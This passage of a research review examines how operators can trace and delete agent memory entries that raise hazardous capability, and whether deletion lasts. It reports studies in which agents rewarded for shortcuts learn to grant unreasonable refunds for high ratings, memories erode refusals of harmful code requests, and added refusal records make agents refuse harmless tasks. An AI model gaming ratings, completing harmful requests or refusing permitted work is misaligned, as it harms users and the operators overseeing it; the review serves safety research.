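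With matched random draws, replay reproduced the restarted agent's output token for token in all 450 comparisons. The theorem guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. A more informative test measured influence that doesn't show in the agent's wording. The agent chose between two similar providers after a user had withdrawn a preference against one of them. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. When the source text was removed but the agent's own notes were kept, the agent avoided it 80% of the time, although it never gave the withdrawn preference as its reason. Replay brought the rate back to 32%. Searching the agent's outputs for the deleted text would have found no problem in either case.

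Replay can't reverse an action that has already affected the outside world, and it doesn't change the weights. It also assumes that the user would have typed the same messages. For a memory store, the length of the replay is probably a greater problem. These sessions ran for about a dozen turns after the information arrived. If an agent read note A in its twentieth task, saved a summary, and used that summary in many of the next 180 tasks, an exact replay could cover most of the agent's history.

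### Records of what each entry came from

A *lineage record* lists, for each entry, the entries the agent wrote it from. An operator who deletes A can then look up everything derived from A, directly or through intermediate entries, without replaying months of work. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) defines the set to delete as the message itself, every reply the model wrote with that message in its context, every reply written with one of those replies in its context, and so on.

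The indirect links are necessary. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a model sees only the last five messages of a conversation. The user gives their home city in the first message. The eighth message, written by the model, still depends on the first because the fourth carried the information forward.

When an agent writes a summary from a hundred messages, it is hard to decide what counts as a source. Ameur and colleagues compared two rules. The cautious rule lists everything in the model's context at the time of writing, while the selective rule lists only the three items most similar in meaning to the new entry. With the larger model, the selective rule left traces of 13 of the 71 secrets in session summaries, and the cautious rule left none. The selective rule left traces because a summary can include a detail from an item that it doesn't resemble overall.

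But the cautious rule deletes far more. If a user deletes a random share $p$ of the messages, an entry written from $f$ messages survives only if all of them do, which has a probability of about

$$(1 - p)^f.$$

With $p$ at 1%, an entry based on four messages survives 96% of the time, and one based on a hundred survives 37% of the time. In the experiment, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the derived entries when the model had summarised whole sessions with earlier summaries in its context, and 3.8% when it had written from four messages at a time.

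The agent can rewrite some of what it loses. When 1% of the messages were deleted, the F1 score for its answers from session summaries fell from 27.8 to 13.8 (out of 100). Rewriting the affected summaries from the remaining messages raised it back to 27.9. Zhao and colleagues had less success with other kinds of memory. Their method rebuilt only 22% of the candidates for repair in one benchmark and 5% in another, largely because cached results and final answers often can't be reconstructed without the deleted input.

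A lineage record's usefulness depends on its coverage. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the material that should have been withdrawn stayed available, because one missing link can hide everything further down the chain. A record also links note B to note A only if the agent copied B from A, not if it learned the same detail in two separate tasks. In that case, only a test that removes both notes will show that B can replace A.

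### How deleted information comes back

After an entry is deleted, the agent may find the information again. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that a model can still learn from text in its context after developers remove dangerous knowledge from its weights, so anyone who supplies that knowledge in the context restores the model's ability to use it. The paper concludes that even perfect removal would not be enough without filtering what the model reads and writes. The argument applies at least as strongly to a memory store. If note A came from a web page, the agent can fetch the page on its next search and write the note again.

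Filtering new entries helps only partly. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that compares each proposed entry with a protected fingerprint of the deleted secret. The filter blocked exact copies but had no effect on summaries already in the store, and its design would also let paraphrases through.

The agent may also reconstruct the deleted information from what remains. In another of their experiments, each secret was a code made of a region, a word and a number. Memory no longer contained the complete code, but it still held the three parts and the rule for joining them. Three small models gave the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases, while matched agents that had never received it gave it in none. Without the number, no model produced the whole code, although the other two parts still appeared in the outputs. Technical knowledge will often be harder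 to reassemble than a code with a published rule, but a capable model can also fill gaps with what it learned in training.

Finally, the agent may relearn the lesson from experience. *When Unlearning Fails* (Ding, Huang and Dong, 2026) measured how much of a deleted behaviour returned in simulated robots that keep training on their own successful runs. The robots learn by changing the model's weights, so the rates don't carry over to text memory, but the experiment separates two causes of return that also matter for a store. Five robots shared a model. After five rounds of training, a request came to delete some of the data, and the robots then trained for eight more rounds. The measure is the average success rate on the deleted behaviour over those eight rounds, divided by the success rate before the request. Each cell gives this ratio for a smaller and a larger model.

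| Deleted data | Retrained without it | MUTE | Never exposed to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A set of runs | 93% / 65% | 32% / 40% | 62% / 44% |
| One robot's data | 80% / 62% | 12% / 15% | 16% / 18% |
| One task | 100% / 81% | 0% / 7% | 0% / 11% |

Retraining failed because the deleted data had already shaped the robots' behaviour in later runs, which stayed in the training set. The clearest case is the last row, where robots never exposed to the task hardly performed it, but the retrained ones recovered most or all of the behaviour. A memory store could have the same problem if the agent wrote its later notes while it was still using A.

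In the first row, the smaller model reached 62% without the deleted runs or anything influenced by them, so much of the behaviour could come from other data. Forgetting in the strict sense would therefore leave most of it in place. That may satisfy a privacy request, which requires only that the data have no further influence, but it would not be enough for an operator who needs a dangerous skill to be absent, however the agent might acquire it.

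Ding and colleagues' method, MUTE, changes the weights, quarantines later runs that the deleted data may have influenced, and repeats its checks as training continues. In the first row it held the behaviour below the never-exposed level, so it did more than undo the deleted data's effect. Its success rate on the remaining tasks was up to 16 percentage points lower than that of retraining. The score meant to identify influenced runs ranked them little better than chance. The method worked because it quarantined almost every run collected after the deleted data entered training, so, like replay, it relied more on timing than on attribution.

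### Choosing what to delete from the four-entry store

The smallest deletions that remove the whole gain are C alone, or A and B together. To choose between them, the operator needs to know what each costs in ordinary work. Let $v$ be the success rate on the hazardous tasks, as before, and $u$ the success rate on ordinary ones. The aim is to find the set of entries $D$ that solves

$$\min_{D \subseteq M}\; u(M) - u(M \setminus D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(M \setminus D) \le 10\%.$$

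Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of ordinary tasks with the general procedure C and on 55% without it:

| Entries deleted | Hazardous tasks | Ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 60% | 80% |
| A | 60% | 80% |
| A and B | 10% | 80% |
| C | 10% | 55% |

Deleting A and B is the better choice here, although C has by far the highest attribution score. The effect may also last longer. An agent that still does ordinary work will probably rediscover the general procedure in C because it helps with that work, and if A and B are still in the store, the hazardous skill returns too. Deleting C would last longer if the detail in A and B were on a public page that the agent can search and the procedure had taken months to develop. Other things being equal, the operator should delete whichever part would be harder for the agent to replace.

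Derived entries change which deletions work. Suppose the agent has also written F, a summary that combines the technical detail from A with the procedure from C. F alone can keep the success rate at 60%, so neither deletion in the table works any longer. The smallest sets that must be deleted together are now C and F, or A, B and F. A lineage record would lead from A to F, and the agent could then write a new summary from C alone, which keeps the useful part. The record would not lead from A to B if the agent had learned the detail in B separately. An operator who followed the record from A would delete A and F but keep B, and the success rate would still be 60%.

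### Testing the agent after the deletion

The first test is to rerun the hazardous tasks with retrieval working normally on the reduced store. The baseline is 10%, the agent's score with no memory, rather than zero. With 400 runs, the standard error at that rate is 1.5 percentage points, so a result of 12% would be consistent with complete removal, but 20% would not.

The tasks should test the skill in several ways, since one question can miss what six would find. Someone should also read a sample of the raw outputs. Saleh and colleagues describe a case in which the scoring software reported that two models had recovered none of the deleted secrets, although the secrets appeared in about three quarters of the replies, in a format the software didn't recognise.

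The second test measures the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks that the operator did not use to decide what to delete. MemAudit's evaluation largely left this out. A lower success rate may mean that the deletion also removed useful entries, and rewriting summaries from the remaining material may recover some of the loss.

In the third test, the operator repeats the other two after further use. The operator copies the cleaned agent into an isolated environment, lets it work and write new entries, and measures the hazardous success rate at intervals. A rise could come from influence that the deletion missed, or from learning that would have happened anyway. To tell these apart, the operator can give the same further tasks to a second agent with a fresh store that holds only C, written out again without reference to A or B. An empty store would be a poor comparison, because C itself makes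 the skill easier to regain.

If the cleaned agent recovers the skill much faster than the second, something derived from A or B is probably still in its store, and the operator should look for it. If both recover at the same speed, deleting more old entries is unlikely to help. The operator would instead have to restrict the agent's tasks, the documents it can fetch or the entries it may write.

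## Whether a gain in hazardous capability can be traced to stored content

An operator who deletes entries to remove a dangerous skill assumes that the capability gain came from the memory store and that a manageable number of entries account for it. The four-entry example was built to satisfy both assumptions. In a real store the operator has to check them, and the published evidence is much better for the first than for the second.

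### From one output to a success rate

Let $T$ be a fixed set of hazardous test tasks, and let $v_t(S)$ be the agent's success rate on task $t$ when its store is $S$ and retrieval works normally. The *capability gain* is

$$G = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \bigl[v_t(M) - v_t(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

To attribute the gain is to say how much of $G$ each entry accounts for. Someone planning a deletion needs a more specific claim, that there is a small set of entries $D$ whose removal eliminates most of the gain. With $v$ as the average of $v_t$ over the tasks, the share of the gain that a deletion removes is

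$$\rho(D) = \frac{v(M) - v(M \setminus D)}{v(M) - v(\varnothing)}.$$

In the four-entry store, $\rho$ is 1 for C, 0 for A, and 1 for A and B together.

If an investigator scores entries by success rate, an entry's Shapley value for the whole test set is the average of its Shapley values on the individual tasks. The same is true of leave-one-out differences. Scores based on the probability of a recorded response can't be averaged this way, because a task that the agent failed has no successful response to score.

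An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose that, across 400 tasks, an entry turns 30 failures into successes and 20 successes into failures. The success rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points, but a user who wants one of those 30 tasks done gets the full benefit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting gains and regressions separately, and cites a study in which the best saved skills did better mainly because they caused fewer regressions.

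### Facts, procedures and precedents

Stored content can raise success on hazardous tasks by supplying a fact the model lacks, a procedure or program that makes it more reliable, or a precedent that makes it less likely to refuse.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of how missing facts affect a model's capability. The researchers filtered text on dual-use biology out of the pretraining data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents. On one version of a benchmark whose harmless questions stand in for hazardous knowledge, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of related text.

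The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models on 1,000 questions with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A few hundred words in the context could therefore supply knowledge that the weights lacked.

The questions were designed so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the abstract. The result shows that a model can read off a missing fact, but not that it can use that fact in a long task. The gain also depended on the model. Versions with extra training that disrupts the processing of hazardous text had trouble answering correctly even when given the abstract.

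The evidence on procedures comes from harmless tasks. *SimSkill* (2026) tested a traffic simulation agent that keeps facts and procedures in separate memories. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the agent solved 34 tasks with no memory, 35 with facts, 37 with procedures and 38 with both. The effects add up exactly, so the Shapley values are 1 task for the facts and 3 for the procedures, though differences this small could easily be chance. Having both memories also cut the median time per task to 1,056 seconds, compared with about 2,400 for either alone. On a test with a time limit, some of that speed would lead to extra successes. With Qwen3.7-Max, however, the agent was slower with both memories than with either alone.

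Saved code may matter more than notes when a task needs an operation that the agent can't otherwise perform. *Mem²Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. GPT-5-Chat scored 18.5% at best without memory, and systems that learned only from experience reached at most 19.8%. Alita, which writes its own tools, scored 72.7%, and the paper's own system, which stores both tools and experience, scored 76.3%. These systems differ in more than their memory, so the gaps only roughly indicate how much the stored tools contribute.

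The record of a completed task may act as a precedent, making the model more willing to carry out the next request, even if the record contains nothing the model didn't know and no method it couldn't devise.

### Telling willingness from ability

The success rate on hazardous tasks is a product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

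Precedents raise the first factor, and facts and procedures raise the second. In the following invented example, an agent has one entry of each type:

| Entries present | Tasks attempted | Success per attempt | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| procedure | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| precedent | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| both | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The Shapley value assigns 48 points of the 72-point gain to the precedent and 24 to the procedure. If the same agent never refused, the precedent would contribute nothing and the procedure would contribute 40 points. Deleting only the precedent would lower the success rate to 16%, but anyone who found another way past the refusals would still have an agent that succeeds 80% of the time.

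An investigator can separate added ability from reduced refusal by repeating the tests where refusal plays no part, using either harmless tasks that need the same steps or a version of the model that has no refusal training. If an entry raises success there too, it adds ability. The investigator can also replace the entry with the record of an unrelated completed task, which keeps the precedent but removes the technical content.

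Results in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) show why the distinction matters. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B accumulated strategies from ordinary software repairs and was then asked for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its rate of successful harmful outputs rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Most of this large apparent gain in capability could be a gain in willingness to attempt the requests. The percentages are consistent with a set of 160 requests, of which the agent declined all but one before it had any memory, and one attempt is too few to measure its ability. After the memory accumulated, it declined 87 requests and succeeded on 33 of the other 73. When the researchers told it to treat its memories only as references, refusals rose to 66.9% and successes fell to 13.1%, although every stored strategy was still in the context.

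An agent that seems to refuse a harmful task is sometimes just unable to complete it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, examined cases in which memories from harmless tasks had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the cases on household tasks, depending on the model, and at most 17% of those on web tasks, the memory had mainly restored the correct output format, which let the agent finish a harmful task it had previously failed. The researchers attributed most of the remaining cases to stored patterns of action, such as opening something and then placing an object in it. Such a pattern could increase ability, willingness or both, and reading the cases can't fully separate the two.

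### What has to be true before a deletion will work

The case for tracing a hazardous gain to particular entries, and then removing it by deleting them, rests on six premises:

1. The gain disappears when the memory store is empty.
2. Retrieval placed the suspected entries in the context during the tests.
3. The entries' scores reflect success on the tests, not the wording of one output.
4. Most of the effect sits in a few entries.
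5. Deleting those entries lowers success on new hazardous tasks and leaves ordinary work intact.
6. The success rate stays low as the agent continues to work.

An operator who can establish only the first premise may still empty the whole store. The other five are needed for anything more selective.

### Emptying the store

In a survey of reported results, Du cites an example from MemoryArena, a test with linked tasks across several sessions. Replacing an agent that manages a memory with one that relies only on a long context lowered task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. The replacement could still read earlier text, so 45% is not the score of an agent with no memory.

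Shao and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on unsafe behaviour. They wrote 40 cases in which past records showed a shortcut being rewarded, such as offering refunds to win high ratings, and tested seven models on them. On average, the models took the harmful shortcut in 71.8% of cases when they had these records and in none when they did not.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, found a less uniform picture. They mixed correct and misleading entries in the stores of agents that answered questions on subjects such as health and finance, or carried out tasks with tools. The table gives the share of responses judged unsafe in the first round:

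| Model | Questions, no memory | Questions, with memory | Tool tasks, no memory | Tool tasks, with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 85.2% | 78.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27.3% | 67.0% | not tested | not tested |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the risks come from memory rather than from gaps in the models' knowledge. Their results for questions support a large effect of memory, but their results for tool tasks do not. The tools returned sensitive or misleading material, which an agent with an empty store presumably still received. Without the no-memory condition, someone could have attributed an unsafe rate of 77% to the store, even though the store contributed nothing to it.

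Even when the effect disappears after the store is emptied, the cause may be the shorter context, which can change a model's behaviour by itself. Zhao and colleagues controlled for this by replacing the retrieved entries with an equal length of extra detail in the instructions. Across five models, the average rate of harmful completions on web tasks was 41.2% before the agent had any memory, 53.4% with memory and 42.6% with the longer instructions. On household tasks the three rates were 23.3%, 29.9% and 22.7%, so length explains little of the increase in either setting.

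This control doesn't show which part of the content mattered. Extra instructions differ from records of completed tasks in many ways, and perhaps any such record would have had the same effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing memory under at least three conditions. For a hazardous gain, a store of similar notes from unrelated work would be a useful third condition alongside the full and empty stores.

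The result also applies only to the system tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that this is true of ablations in general, because the parts of an agent interact. If a developer replaces the model with one that already knows the missing fact, the agent may reach the same success rate with an empty store.

### Entries that reached the context

A log is enough to check whether retrieval returned an entry. However, the experiments on retrieval logs showed that we usually can't tell from the log how much credit each entry deserves.

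Shao and colleagues came close to tracing a change in behaviour to one event. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became unsafe. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. They infer that it then learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

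The explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the logs. The agent had other interactions in the same interval, and with only ten queries, each changed answer moves the unsafe rate by ten points. Two further runs would test the explanation directly, one with the refund record deleted from the round-60 store and one with it added to the round-50 store. If the record is responsible, the unsafe rate should fall after the deletion and rise after the addition. If the rate doesn't fall after the deletion, the agent may already have written the lesson into later entries.

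### Scoring entries by test success

Two systems compute Shapley values for memories from the quality of an agent's answers, both on harmless tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner*, present DG-Mem, which helps models answer mathematical and scientific questions that include images. It stores worked examples and general rules. To score the rules in a category, it takes a training problem, selects several subsets of the rules and runs the model once with each subset. A correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. From these results the system estimates each rule's Shapley value $\Delta_q(r)$ for the problem $q$, then averages over the $n_r$ problems on which it tested the rule:

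$$U(r) = \frac{1}{n_r} \sum_q \Delta_q(r).$$

If the values were exact, this average would be the rule's share of the gain in success rate across those problems, which is what someone investigating a hazardous gain wants to know. DG-Mem then ranks rules for retrieval by both their similarity to the question and $U(r)$.

The estimates are noisy. The system records a result of 0 for any subset it hasn't tested. Suppose the model always answers correctly, so none of its three rules matters. If the system tests only the empty set, the full set and the first rule alone, the first rule gets a value of 1/3 and the other two get −1/6 each. Drawing the subsets at random makes these errors cancel over many problems, but a rule tested on few problems may keep a misleading score. Wang and colleagues also warn that small random differences between runs can flip the sign of a minor effect.

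The scores still contained useful information. With Gemini-3-Flash, adding them to the ranking raised accuracy on held-out questions from 91.0% to 91.6% on one benchmark, from 84.0% to 84.7% on a second and from 75.0% to 77.1% on a third. These small gains came from reordering rules, not deleting them. The whole memory raised average accuracy by 2.3 to 12.5 points across four models, although it lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on one benchmark from 75.1% to 73.6%.

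Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemLens*, use Shapley values to decide what to keep. Their study assistant splits past conversations into sentences and summaries. For a question $q$, the value of a set of these units is

$$V_q(S) = \text{Score}(\text{answer with } S) - \text{Score}(\text{answer without memory}).$$

A language model gives the scores. The system estimates each unit's Shapley value from sampled subsets, with a sampling budget of 20 to 100, and discards units with values below a threshold. The demonstration uses more than 2,000 simulated study sessions about databases and 500 test questions.

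An operator could reverse the threshold to discard the entries that help most on hazardous tasks. But MemLens measures value with a small substitute model, by default Qwen2.5-7B. A fact that is new to the small model may already be familiar to the agent, so it could score high even though deleting it would change nothing. A more dangerous error is that a technical note only the stronger agent can use could score near zero and be kept.

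### One document or 200 notes

Suppose two agents both improve from 20% to 60% on a set of hazardous tasks. The first has one document with a fact that all the newly solved tasks need. The second has 200 notes, each of which adds 0.2 points regardless of the others. In both cases memory is responsible for the full 40 points. Deleting the top-ranked entry removes all 40 points from the first agent. Deleting the top ten from the second removes

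$$10 \times 0.2 = 2$$

of the 40 points, so $\rho = 0.05$, and the agent still succeeds 58% of the time. The scores could be perfectly accurate and the deletion would still fail.

In practice, the scores for the 200 notes would also be misleading. If every note really adds 0.2 points, but each score has an independent random error of about 3 points, the ten highest scores would average about 6 points. The operator would add them up and conclude that those ten notes explained more than the whole gain, but deleting them would make almost no difference.

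More testing is not a realistic way to remove that error. With success rates near 50%, comparing two conditions with $n$ runs each gives a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. An effect of 40 percentage points is twice its standard error with 13 runs per condition, but an effect of 0.2 points needs 500,000. Even large differences can be hard to confirm with few runs. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), an agent won 3 of 10 games without stored skills and 6 of 10 with them. By a standard test, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

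Another test takes less compute and can distinguish the two situations without scoring any entry. The operator deletes a random half of the store, measures the success rate, restores the store and repeats with other halves. For the agent with one crucial document, about half of these deletions remove the whole gain and the others remove none of it. For the agent with 200 notes, every deletion removes about 20 points. With 100 runs for each of ten random halves, the standard error is about 5 points per half, small enough to see the difference.

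It is unknown whether hazardous gains more often come from a few sources or from many, but there are reasons to expect many of them to be spread out. The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is the simplest example. A single abstract contains the answer to each question, so attributing any one output should be easy. But the 1,000 questions came from 1,000 abstracts. If each abstract answers one question, deleting an abstract lowers the overall success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so no small set of abstracts explains the gain.

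Precedents may be even more widely spread. Every memory in the main experiments by Zhao and colleagues came from a harmless task, and the agent retrieved only three at a time. The rate of harmful completions still rose for every model, and it rose further when the agent retrieved more memories. If almost any record of a completed task makes the agent more willing to act, then after the operator deletes the three it retrieved, it will retrieve three others. The operator would have to change how the agent uses its memory, or stop it from using memory on sensitive requests.

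Redundancy between whole parts of a memory system, as well as between pairs of notes, is a further obstacle. In *RecMem* (2026), removing the memory of past episodes lowered a score for long conversations only from 81.10 to 79.94, because stored facts partly covered the loss. DG-Mem also shows some overlap. On its hardest benchmark, rules alone and examples alone each added 4.4 points. Before the system used Shapley values for ranking, the two together added 6.0 points, less than the 8.8 expected if their gains simply added up.

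### New hazardous tasks and ordinary work

An operator who uses the same tasks to choose which entries to delete and to test the deletion will overestimate its effect, because some entries rank highly by luck. It is better to choose the entries using half of the tasks and test the deletion on the other half.

A general procedure should help with new tasks of the same type, so deleting it should hurt performance on them. Deleting isolated facts should hurt only the tasks that depend on those facts. If an operator deleted the abstracts behind 500 of the questions in *Deep Ignorance*, a model that relied on them would fail those questions but could still answer the other 500. The deletion would look successful if the operator tested only the first 500.

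Xie and colleagues ran an experiment similar to selective deletion, in which they gave agents a tool to correct misleading memory entries before answering. On questions, memory had raised Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate by 34.7 points in the first round, and the tool lowered it by 19.5 points. Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate fell from 67.0% to 19.0%, below its 27.3% without memory. It probably fell below the no-memory rate because agents in this condition could also search the web. On tool tasks, where agents could correct entries but not search, Gemini's rate fell only from 74.7% to 54.2%.

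The misleading entries contained errors, so the tool would be little help against accurate notes that support a dangerous skill.

Protecting ordinary work is also difficult, even when nothing is deleted. When Zhao and colleagues added records of refused requests to an agent's memory, harmful completions fell sharply, but so did success on harmless tasks, apparently because the agent refused too often. An operator who measured only the hazardous tasks would have missed the drop on harmless ones.

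### Keeping the success rate low

A low success rate right after deletion may not last, because the agent can retrieve summaries of the deleted text, find the source again or relearn the skill. The customer-service agent changed suddenly within ten rounds, which suggests that a single check a week later might miss the capability's return or catch it too late.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lack dual-use knowledge only until someone supplies it in the context. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that controls access to its model could therefore leave this knowledge out of the weights and connect a database of it only for trusted users. The company could then withdraw the knowledge by disconnecting the database, without having to attribute anything to individual entries.

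They also note that when harmful information is easy to search for, a model with a search tool may add little danger, because a person could search for it directly. A rise in the agent's test score may then overstate the danger that stored content adds, and so may a fall in the score after that content is deleted.

There is little evidence on how long repairs last. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that drew on a pool of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found little evidence on repairing what an agent derived from unsafe content, or on testing the agent after it resumes learning. They argue that a score taken immediately after an intervention can't show whether the intervention repaired the cause or only stopped one event.

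### The missing experiment

None of these studies traces a measured gain in hazardous capability to individual stored entries and then confirms the result by deleting them. The safety studies compare agents with and without memory, or with different types of memory, and mostly measure unsafe behaviour rather than ability. DG-Mem and MemLens score individual memories, but on mathematics, science and database questions. O'Brien and colleagues measure knowledge related to a hazard, but they chose the text that supplies it, so there was nothing to trace. A developer may have run the full experiment privately, since the results would be sensitive.

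The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* are public and would be a reasonable place to start. Researchers could attach a store of several hundred abstracts to one of these models and measure its accuracy on the harmless stand-in questions with the store full and empty. A second team, not told which abstracts matter, could then choose ten entries to delete using only the scores. The researchers would measure what share of the gain the deletion removes on new questions, and how much accuracy the model loses on unrelated biology questions.

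The researchers could vary how concentrated the gain is by writing one set of questions that all depend on the same abstract and another in which each question depends on a different one. A third set could require two abstracts together, with a duplicate of one of them elsewhere in the store, to match the structure of the four-entry example. Multiple-choice questions wouldn't cover long tasks, saved code or refusals, but a method that couldn't find the right entries under these conditions would be very unlikely to find them in a working agent's store.
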